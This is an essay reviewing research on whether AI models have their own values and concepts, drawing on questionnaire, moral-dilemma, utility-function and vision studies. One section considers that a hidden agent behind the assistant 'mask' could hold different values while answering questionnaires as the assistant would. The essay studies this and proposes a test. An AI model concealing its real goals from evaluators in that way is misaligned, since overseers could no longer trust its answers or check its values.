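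Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a wealth tax is fair, in 20 versions that mean the same thing, and the model says it is in 11 of them. This is no evidence of an opinion, because a fair coin tossed 20 times favours one side by at least 11 to 9 about 82 per cent of the time. If the model calls the tax fair in 19 versions, chance is a poor explanation, because a coin would produce a split at least that lopsided about once in 25,000 attempts. Intermediate results are easy to overrate. A coin splits at least 15 to 5 about 4 per cent of the time, so if a researcher tested all 62 statements of the Political Compass Test this way, chance alone would produce such a split on two or three of them.

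A model that answers "fair" in 19 of 20 versions of a question is very unlikely to be answering at random, but it may be choosing an option for its position. If "fair" came first in every version, a model that always picked the first option would score 20. Putting "fair" first in only half the versions would reduce that model's score to 10. If the model being tested still scored 19, the researcher could reasonably call the opinion stable and would then have to find out how many people share it.

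Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, ran a larger test of this kind on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered, reversed the order of the options, and had models reply either with a number or with the words of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. This seriously weakens the claim that a model has, for example, German values. It is less damaging to the claim that a model has opinions at all, because country averages leave out most of the variation among people, and even two neighbours can disagree by far more than 0.114.

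Khan and colleagues also had models judge pairs of cover letters that had the same content but expressed different cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models' preferences changed when they had to explain their reasoning first. Preferences on some values also changed when the models answered as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. These changes to the prompt are less obviously trivial than reversing a list, since people may also judge differently after thinking a decision through.

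In another experiment, Khan and colleagues instructed the models to answer as people from particular countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers differed from real people's about six times as much, on average, as answers from different countries differed from one another. Prompts that a program had optimized for the task reduced the ratio to about two. The models' answers were unlike any country's, but they were also erratic, so they may not reflect a perspective, which requires some regularity.

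A model can have a stable overall tendency even when its individual answers vary. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* cites a 2024 study by Rozado in which models leaned in the same political direction across several questionnaires. Such a general lean is more credible than a model's answer to any one item, but it is also easier to attribute to the model's training data.

### A bias towards doing nothing and a bias towards "no"

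The best-known evidence of a moral difference between models and people comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). The first of its four studies gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative American sample and to four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a chat version of Llama 3.1. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, tested reworded dilemmas and everyday problems adapted from Reddit.

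People often judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias, and Cheung and colleagues found it stronger in the models than in people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a hated job that benefits many people. Human participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

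The other bias, which was new, was a tendency to answer "no" even when the question was reversed. For example, if a person is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem, many models would answer "no" both when asked whether the person should leave the call to help and when asked whether the person should stay on the call. According to 404 Media, reversing the question this way produced a gap of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no" in people, and gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

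Omission bias could be part of a perspective, since it is a consistent way of weighing actions against omissions, but it is an exaggerated form of a human bias. People don't show the bias towards "no", but it makes a model's decision depend on how the question is worded, so it can hardly be a stable way of weighing the roommate's needs.

Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of both biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chat version had both biases. The base model had neither, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. Since the biases were absent before post-training and present afterwards, post-training probably introduced them. Cheung and colleagues draw this conclusion cautiously, and it rests on a single family of models. The base model may also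 have shown no bias only because it answered almost at random. To rule this out, researchers would have to check that its answers depend on the content of the dilemmas.

A model might favour "no" because of the word itself, because it usually comes second in the list of options, or because it rejects whatever the question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models leaned towards "no" whether it signalled agreement or disagreement, which suggests that the word itself attracts them. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated the three possible causes by exchanging "approve" for "oppose", reversing the printed order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The experiment tested ten recent models on 20 dilemmas, with different amounts of reasoning, in a total of 1.35 million trials.

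On Huang's scale, a model that says "no" to everything scores −1 and a consistent model scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when it answered without reasoning, although some of the data were incomplete. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. When the labels were neutral, the model had no detectable tendency to reject proposals. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna scored only −0.08 on the usual test, but with neutral labels it leaned strongly (+0.42) towards affirming whatever the question proposed. More reasoning reduced this to +0.22.

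Huang also had the models rate each course of action numerically and, in a separate test, state a decision in their own words. The ratings varied little between equivalent forms of the question and agreed well with the free answers (median correlation 0.87). So these models seem to have fairly stable judgements about the dilemmas, which a yes-or-no format can hide. This is more encouraging for questionnaires than the findings of Khan and colleagues, who tested older models on different material. However, the dilemmas are well known, and the models may have met them in training. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, ranked the dilemmas differently from the others, and consistently so across formats. A different perspective would produce this kind of regularity, but Huang measured how the model differed from other models and did not set out to compare models with people.

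### Choices that fit a utility function

A system could have stable opinions on many questions without those opinions forming a larger pattern. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claim that models' opinions do form one, and that it becomes more coherent as models grow more capable. They gave models pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or another, and had them choose the one they preferred. Repeating this over many pairs, in both orders, gives a probability for each pair that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

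They then looked for a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes that accounts for the choices. In their version, each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has one of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts the numbers until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones. No set of numbers fits well if the model prefers a cure to a treaty, the treaty to a painting and the painting to the cure. A good fit therefore means that the choices mostly follow a single ranking.

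Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted numbers to compare how much models valued different lives. They reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China significantly above lives in the United States. Few people would endorse this ranking, and the developers presumably didn't intend it.

Khan and colleagues suspected that the forced choice caused the preference for some countries. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, using a four-point scale without a neutral option and a five-point scale with one. The model again favoured some countries on the four-point scale, but it chose "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

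This shows that the ranking depends on the format, but not that the model has no leaning. Post-training encourages a model to say that all lives are equal, but it may still favour some lives when it must choose. On the other hand, a consistent choice may not reflect a value. Someone who must repeatedly choose between two identical coins may always take the left one without considering it more valuable. Averaging over both orders removes that habit but not every other influence, such as how often a country's name appears near the word "crisis" in the training text. To separate a value from such an influence, researchers could check whether the same ranking affects tasks that never mention a choice between lives, such as drafting a budget for disaster relief.

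A model's utility function can be perfectly coherent without being unusual. For example, a model that had absorbed one newspaper's outlook might rank outcomes consistently. More capable models may also be better at recognizing that two questions are the same, which would make their choices more coherent without changing what they favour. *Utility Engineering* therefore supports the claim that models have values in some sense more strongly than the claim that those values differ from everything in human writing.

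### Whose view the answers express

These studies treat the answers as the model's own. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds dispute this in *Role play with large language models* (2023), where they describe a chatbot as playing a character. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and answers questions about it, but a language model can say it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer several times, the model may name a different object each time, and all of them may fit its earlier replies. On this view, a model that states an opinion may have held none until it produced the sentence, and another run might have produced a character who disagreed.

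The persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah also treats the assistant as a character, but one that post-training has made fairly stable. This would explain why Huang found stable judgements in finished chatbots. It also fits Cheung and colleagues' comparison, since a bias that appears only after post-training plausibly belongs to the assistant that post-training creates. If this view is right, a questionnaire would measure the assistant's values much as it measures a person's.

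A more worrying possibility is that another agent is using the assistant as a mask. AI researchers often picture this as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a smiling face. Marks and colleagues discuss this as one end of a range of views. At the other end, the network resembles a neutral engine that simulates characters and has no aims of its own. An agent behind the mask could have very different values from the assistant's and still answer any questionnaire as the assistant would.

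Varying the character a model plays might help settle this, whereas asking the assistant about its values again cannot. A model playing a nurse, a pirate and a medieval monk should give different answers to most moral questions. If all three shared an odd preference that suited none of them, and the base model had it too, the preference would probably not come from a role. It could still be a simple bias, such as a tendency to pick the first option on a list, rather than a value held by a hidden agent. A hidden agent would become a likely explanation only if the preference also guided choices in many different tasks.

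### Values in ordinary conversations

Users rarely give chatbots surveys, and Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) instead examined real conversations with Claude. It started with about 700,000 anonymized conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the roughly 308,000 that involved some subjective judgement. Another Claude model then listed the values expressed in Claude's replies, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice or "historical accuracy" in discussions of disputed events. The list contained 3,307 different values. The most common were ordinary professional ones, including helpfulness, clarity and transparency.

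Studying Claude's conversations with users avoids forced choices and artificial dilemmas, but the users decide what Claude talks about, and Claude often repeats their values back to them. It strongly supported the user's values in about 28 per cent of the conversations and strongly resisted them in about 3 per cent, usually when the user wanted something unethical. Anthropic suggests that these rare conflicts may reveal Claude's deepest values, much as people show what matters to them under pressure. But they may just as well reveal what post-training penalized most heavily.

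The study has no human comparison group. Teachers, counsellors and programmers answering the same requests might also have expressed clarity and helpfulness most often. A Claude model labelled the replies, so it would have tended to sort them by distinctions it already had. If Claude's replies expressed a value with no human name, the model would probably have labelled it as a familiar one.

### What two copies of Claude talk about

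For the Claude 4 system card, its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic let two copies of Opus 4 talk to each other without a human user and with little instruction except that they could discuss whatever they liked. In at least nine out of ten conversations, they soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They typically went on to express gratitude to each other and discuss cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words and rows of emoji, and some conversations ended in near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not deliberately trained the model to do this. The same themes appeared in about 13 per cent of a set of safety tests in which the model was given specific tasks, some of them harmful.

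The pattern is impressively regular, holding across many conversations and sometimes overriding a task. But its content is thoroughly human. People have written a great deal about meditation and oneness, and many stories in which machines become conscious and wonder what they are. Such stories often describe a situation like that of two AI systems with no assignment, so the models may have continued a familiar plot.

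The setting probably contributes too. In a normal conversation, a user brings up practical matters and eventually leaves, but two polite assistants can keep agreeing indefinitely, each reply a little warmer than the last. The writer Scott Alexander argues in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) that such feedback would make a slight leaning overwhelming. If spiritual talk made up 1 per cent of the first message and each reply increased its share by a fifth, it would make up about 95 per cent after 25 replies. On this account, the conversations reveal something about Claude's character but greatly exaggerate it.

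Later research on other models points to a different conclusion. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues studied open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found a pattern of activation that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant persona. The pattern tended to weaken in conversations that required the model to reflect on its own nature. When the researchers suppressed it strongly, the models often spoke in a mystical, theatrical style. They also found the pattern in base models, where it made characters such as consultants and coaches more likely and spiritual ones less likely.

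If Claude works in the same way, the spiritual conversations may show what happens when Claude slips out of its assistant character, whereas Alexander's explanation treats them as that character taken to an extreme. Researchers could test the two explanations by measuring the assistant pattern in Claude's activations as a conversation between two copies turns towards cosmic unity. The pattern should fade if Claude is slipping out of character and stay strong if the character is becoming more extreme.

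## Mistakes in seeing: where image models and people part

An image classifier doesn't play an assistant character, and it is unlikely to be repeating anyone's opinion. People supply the labels it learns from, but hardly anyone has claimed that a cat with an elephant's skin is an elephant. If a classifier labels such a cat an elephant, the cause probably lies in how it processes pictures. People also agree about what most pictures show, far more than they agree about moral dilemmas, so researchers can tell when a person or a network has made a mistake.

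We can learn more about how someone solves a problem from their mistakes than from their accuracy. If two students each get 90 out of 100 sums right, a teacher will suspect a shared method if they miss the same ten, and different methods if one fails on long division and the other on fractions. As networks approach human accuracy, their scores distinguish them less from people, and the comparison depends on the few cases that either gets wrong.

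### Counting shared mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this idea into a measure called error consistency. Two observers label the same images, and the researcher finds the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. Accurate observers agree on most images anyway, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is

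c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If c_obs is the observed agreement, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose two people each label 90 of 100 images correctly. By chance they would both be right on 81 images and both wrong on one, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If they share five of their ten mistakes, they are both right on 85 images and both wrong on five. The observed agreement is 0.90, and κ is 0.08 divided by 0.18, or about 0.44. κ would be 1 if they shared all ten mistakes and about −0.11 if they shared none.

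Geirhos and his co-authors compared the errors people made with those of convolutional networks, the standard design at the time, which scan an image with small filters. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the average error consistency was 0.33 between two people, but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. CORnet-S, a network whose designers had modelled it on the visual system of primates, also had a consistency of 0.07 with people but reached 0.71 with ResNet-50, so the two networks' errors were much more like each other's than like people's.

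The measure ignores which wrong answer an observer gives, so it counts as agreement when a person mistakes a blurred dog for a bear and a network labels it an oven. A low value can also come from carelessness, since someone who presses buttons at random shares few mistakes with anyone. Carelessness can't explain the result for these networks, because they agreed closely with one another.

### The cat with an elephant's skin

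An earlier experiment explains some of what the networks had in common. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. They made 1,280 images with the shape of one kind of object and the texture of another, such as a cat covered in grey, wrinkled elephant skin. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of sixteen categories. They were told there was no right or wrong answer. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 per cent matched the shape. The figure was 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and between 17 and 43 per cent for three other networks.

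This looks like a difference in perspective, though one that depends on the training data. People and networks gave the same answers on ordinary photographs, but when shape and texture conflicted, people mostly went by shape and networks by texture. Anyone who knew this could predict a network's answer to a new conflicting image. The researchers trained another ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which each photograph was redone in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. This network chose shape 81 per cent of the time.

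Texture was good enough for ordinary ImageNet. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain the outline of a cat, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. On the repainted photographs, the figure was 10 per cent, even after training on them. This supports the view that a system's concepts follow from its task, since the same full-image network learned to rely on shape when the task required it.

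The usual score for this preference, shape bias, is easy to misread because it leaves out answers that match neither shape nor texture. It is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. A network that gives 8 shape answers, 2 texture answers and 90 others has a shape bias of 80 per cent, the same as one that gives 80 shape answers and 20 texture answers. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that repainting doesn't separate the cues cleanly. In some images, outlines from the texture picture survive, so an answer counted as texture may be based on shape. Such leaks can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 96 and 22 per cent, but small gaps between recent models are less reliable.

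### Patterns that mislead a network

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, often by too little for people to notice, to change a network's answer. To turn a bear into a truck, an attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's score for "truck", changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this until the label changes, though people still see a bear. Networks with other designs and other training data often misclassify the same altered image, which suggests that the attack does not depend only on accidents of the photographs used to train the first network.

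Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the altered pixels carry real information. They altered each training photograph so that a network gave it a wrong label, then relabelled the photograph to match. The resulting training set looked like nonsense to people, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as birds. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs.

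The new network labelled far more of them correctly than chance would predict. The parts of its training images that people could see did not indicate the right labels, so it must have learned from the faint patterns that the alterations had added, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats. Ilyas and his co-authors call these patterns non-robust features. They predict the label well, but tiny changes destroy them and people cannot make sense of them. If this is right, a network that labels the altered bear a truck is responding to a real sign of trucks that people overlook, which would be strong evidence for a concept that no human has.

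In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether such features belong to the world or to the networks' own processing. In an earlier version of the argument, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), he compares them to lens flare. The streaks in a photograph reliably indicate a bright light nearby, but the camera's lens produces them. He also connects the question to Goodman's "grue", which fits all past observations as well as "green" does. Successful prediction therefore can't show whether a feature belongs to the world, because lens flare would pass the test that Ilyas and his colleagues set. A more informative test would check whether the patterns still predict the right label when the camera, the lighting and the file format all change.

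*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a different explanation. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap and a small change to the image can disturb many of them at once. On this account, a network could be easy to mislead even if people would recognize all its features. The two explanations are compatible, since some adversarial images may exploit real regularities and others may exploit the overlap.

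### Whether people respond to the same patterns

The claim that people cannot make sense of these patterns can be tested. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people several kinds of adversarial images, including some that looked like television static, and asked them to guess which label a machine had given. Participants guessed better than chance for most of the images. Dujmović and colleagues, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement between participants and machines was weak and varied greatly from person to person and image to image. They attributed much of it to educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, which helped because participants had only a few labels to choose from. With better controls, agreement fell almost to chance.

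Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested people without asking them to guess what a machine would do. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of a photograph side by side for as long as they liked. For example, one version of an omelette photograph was altered to make networks favour "cat" and the other to make them favour "truck". In some rounds people had to choose the more cat-like version, and in others the more truck-like one. Their choices changed with the question, which would not have happened if they had only been choosing the clearer picture.

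At the smallest setting, no colour value changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. People still chose the version that networks favoured 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. A network not used to make the images chose it 85.3 per cent of the time. The effect on people was reliable across hundreds of participants and grew with the size of the alteration. But people made few mistakes when asked to say what a single altered image showed.

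So people are sensitive to at least some of these patterns but give them very little weight when the object is in plain view. People and networks therefore seem to differ more in how they weigh the patterns than in their concepts. Veerabadran and his co-authors made their images using several networks together, which favours patterns that networks share. A pattern peculiar to one network might not affect people at all.

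### Images that a network treats as the same

An adversarial image looks unchanged to people but gets a different label from a network. Researchers can also search for the reverse, an image that a network treats as equivalent to a photograph but that looks nothing like it to people. Human vision also treats some physically different stimuli as equivalent. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light. Scientists call such pairs metamers.

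Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They recorded a network's activations at one layer for a photograph, then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced almost the same activations at that layer. All later layers depend only on that one, so the network also gave both images the same label. People then tried to sort the images into sixteen categories.

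Images matched to the photograph at an early layer resembled it, and people could name the object. Most images matched at one of the last layers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance at naming it. This held for all ten standard image networks in the first experiments. Metamers of two speech-recognition networks also sounded like noise to listeners. Camp holds that a perspective determines which things count as the same, and by that standard these networks differ greatly from people.

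Texture doesn't explain the result, because networks trained on the repainted version of ImageNet produced metamers that were just as unrecognizable. People more often recognized metamers from networks given adversarial training, in which developers alter images to mislead the network and teach it to give the original labels anyway. Even so, people recognized these metamers much less often than ordinary photographs.

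The metamers, however, show that much of what sets each network apart from people also sets it apart from other networks. When Feather and her co-authors gave one network's late-layer metamers to other networks, those networks generally failed to recognize them too. The images that people found hardest were also the hardest for other networks. This seems to conflict with the high error consistency between networks, but the two tests use very different images. Networks that fail on the same distorted photographs can still differ in which kinds of noise they classify as a cat.

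The method is also uneven, because researchers can search a network for its strangest equivalences but cannot search a human brain in the same way. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes how much the choice of images can matter. In a 2016 study, researchers cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer name the object. The last small reduction lowered people's success by 71 percentage points on average and networks' by 14, which suggested that people relied on features networks lacked. But the researchers had used people's failures to decide when to stop reducing the images. When another study used a network's failures instead, the network's success showed a fairly large drop and people's a small one.

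Feather and her co-authors acknowledge that individual people might have strange equivalences that nobody can find. They reply mainly that changes to training and design removed many of the networks' peculiarities, so a system can recognize objects without so many of them. This makes it less likely that people have as many as standard networks do.

### Training networks towards human judgements

Training should also be able to reduce a model's differences from people. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They trained one network to reproduce people's judgements of which images are most alike, then used it as a teacher to adjust other large image networks. The adjusted networks matched human judgements better on both broad distinctions, such as animals versus vehicles,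 and finer ones. They also coped better with unfamiliar images.

This is good evidence that machine vision does not have to arrange categories as the original networks did. It is weaker evidence that the adjusted networks share a human perspective, because a network can resemble people on one test but not on another. Training on repainted photographs, for example, gave networks a human-like preference for shape, but their metamers remained unrecognizable to people.

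Adversarial training can make a network more like people in one respect and less like them in another. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) found that the more adversarial training networks had received, the more they favoured shape, as people do. But they also became more vulnerable to ordinary damage to an image, and turning a picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

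### What has changed in newer models

The same study compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 kinds of unusual image, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. By 2021 the best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of them. Training set size made the largest difference, and some networks learned from hundreds of millions of images instead of one million. Several newer kinds of network also relied more on shape, though none as much as people. Larger training sets often brought a network's mistakes closer to people's, but a substantial gap remained.

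Noise and blur are common in web images, so they may no longer be unfamiliar to networks trained on those images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that almost never occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. The best network labelled 67.5 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 55.2 per cent for the best of 19 people and 47 per cent for the average person. Two multimodal models, which take both text and images, scored 54.1 per cent (GPT-4o) and 50.2 per cent (Gemini 1.5 Pro), though both date from 2024 and are now several generations old.

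Error consistency between people and the networks ranged from about 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks have become more accurate without becoming more human-like, but the figures alone don't establish this. Only one participant saw each image, so error consistency between two people couldn't be measured. It was only 0.33 in the 2020 experiment, but that experiment used different images. For the images Li and colleagues used, 0.4 could be low or about as close as two people get.

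Li and colleagues' results with stickers are more informative. The stickers were small patches from other photographs, and they hid between 66 and 92 per cent of the object on average, depending on the level of distortion. The best network labelled 53 per cent of the images correctly and the best person 36 per cent. They suspect that the networks used bits of background still visible between the patches. People may be able to use the same clues, but they had only two and a half seconds to look.

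Shape bias is harder to interpret in multimodal models, because the wording of a request can change it. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that prompts could push these models towards shape or texture without much effect on accuracy. With neutral wording, the models often behaved as they did when the prompt favoured shape, so they no longer seem to have a strong preference for texture by default. A person asked about the skin could also answer "elephant", so this flexibility does not in itself distinguish the models from people.

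Some biases in newer models look more like quirks of the test than settled preferences. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025), a model had to pick the odd one out from a set in which one object had a unique shape and another a unique colour. Its preferences were fairly steady for sets of four or more objects. With three objects, for unknown reasons, it favoured shape more strongly, and the effect of presenting the objects as images rather than text was reversed. A settled preference between shape and colour should not depend on whether there are three objects or four.

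Models give more consistent answers when a picture conflicts with a written word. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gave seven models a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" written over it and told them to name the animal they saw. Six of the seven answered "dog" in all 50 attempts, in both English and Chinese. The seventh, Grok 4 Fast, answered "cat" 12 times in English and never in Chinese. The drawing had little detail, and the models might have answered "cat" more often if shown a photograph. Researchers would also need to give people the same instruction, since some of them might answer "dog" too.

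Many cruder mistakes have become rarer. Older systems that described pictures often recognized the people in a complicated scene but left them out of the description. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found few such omissions in multimodal models. The models still misidentified things, though. Gemini, for example, mistook a lamp for a second gun.

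Models often repeat the mistakes that remain. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), current models had to list every object in a picture or every item on a computer screen, and they tended to miss or invent the same things when asked again. Telling them not to miss anything had no measurable effect, and more reasoning did not always help. On 20 screens, GPT-6.1's default reasoning setting added about 16 false items per screen without reducing the number it missed. Because the mistakes recur, chance or careless wording is a poor explanation for them, but a lack of ability could still be the cause. A second model shared only part of the first one's tendency to err, so the mistakes vary from model to model. Determining whether they also differ from human mistakes requires comparing them with the mistakes people make on the same pictures and screens.

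## Whether language models apply concepts as people do

Exams work because people tend to misunderstand things in the same ways. A pupil who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can find the mistake with one well-chosen question. Developers now give language models many of the exams that people take, and often treat a high mark as a sign that the model understands the subject. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this inference is sound only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people, because a model with other misunderstandings could pass the exam without having the concept.

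### How a model could pass without understanding

Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function that classifies every text as a correct use of the concept or not. Only one interpretation is correct, and people's interpretations come from a limited set. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any person who answers all of them correctly must hold the correct interpretation. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation is incorrect. The term refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

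Suppose people understand "haiku" in only three ways. Some correctly take it to mean a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables, some think the pattern is five, eight and five, and some count any poem of three lines. Asking whether a certain 5-8-5 poem is a haiku would then be a keystone question, because only people with the right concept would say no. But a machine might accept 5-7-5 poems only if they begin with a vowel. It would also say no, and so pass, but it would reject most real haiku.

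Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, the zero-sum game and the sunk cost fallacy. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could also apply the concept. The model had to say whether examples fitted the concept, write new examples under constraints (such as including the word "gravity"), and edit examples so that they did or did not fit.

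The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They then got about 28 per cent of the classification questions wrong, and failed 40 per cent of the writing tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. The published figure for classification is 0.55, because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't rhyme.

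Mancoridis and colleagues consider this combination of answers impossible for a person, but they did not give people the same tasks. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students often memorize definitions they cannot apply. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) takes it as common knowledge that someone can get perfect marks on an exam without understanding the subject. If so, a definition alone is not a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and simulated keystones that also required several correct classifications. Models that passed these did only modestly better on further questions.

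The results also vary between subjects in a way that a general failure to understand wouldn't explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of psychological biases, but got 31 per cent of the classification questions about them wrong. These asked whether a Reddit post's author showed a certain bias, and three psychologists set the answer key by majority vote, so some of Claude's "errors" may be defensible readings. In game theory, Gemini 2.0 failed every writing task. Many of these required a table of payoffs that met exact numerical conditions, and a person who knew the definition might also make mistakes without pencil and paper.

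### Whether the misunderstandings are consistent

A model that misapplies "slant rhyme" may have a different concept of slant rhyme or no settled concept at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write examples and non-examples of slant rhyme and other concepts, then judge in a separate conversation whether each one fit the concept. A model with an odd but stable concept should recognize its own examples. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so at least some of its mistakes seem to come from the lack of a settled concept.

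Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were much more consistent. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself in 1.5 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 2 per cent. But DeepSeek-R1 got 24 per cent of the earlier classification questions wrong. Its answers were consistent with one another but often differed from those of the people who wrote the answer key, as we would expect if the model had a different concept.

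I doubt this happened. DeepSeek-R1 got 9 per cent of the classification questions wrong in game theory, where answers can be calculated, but 41 per cent in psychology, where they were a matter of opinion. It was also less consistent on harder material. In another test, models wrote and answered their own questions, introduced subtle errors into some of the answers and then graded them all. DeepSeek-R1's grades differed from the expected ones in a quarter of cases, though a model that introduced an error badly would also produce such a mismatch. A rule inferred from some of DeepSeek-R1's classifications would be better evidence of a different concept if it predicted the model's answers to new examples.

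### Changing a familiar problem

Another way to test how a model reaches correct answers is to alter a problem it probably saw in training while keeping the underlying rule the same. A model that applies the rule should do about as well as before, while one that relies on resemblance to known examples should do worse.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3 with 57 undergraduates on puzzles about strings of letters. In one such puzzle, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the task is to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of puzzle.

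Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with made-up alphabets. In one of them, b and u are swapped, so the alphabet begins a u c d, and b follows t. If a u c d changes to a u c e, then q r s t should change to q r s b, but a solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer q r s u. Other puzzles used symbols instead of letters.

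On the simplest puzzles, people answered 75 per cent correctly across all the alphabets, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-3 and 45 per cent for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell sharply as the alphabets became stranger. The models could usually give the next letter in a new alphabet, so they had not simply failed to process it. The difference was smaller on harder puzzles, where people also did badly. With one extra complication, such as a target string in reverse order, people scored 36 per cent and GPT-4 scored 27 per cent.

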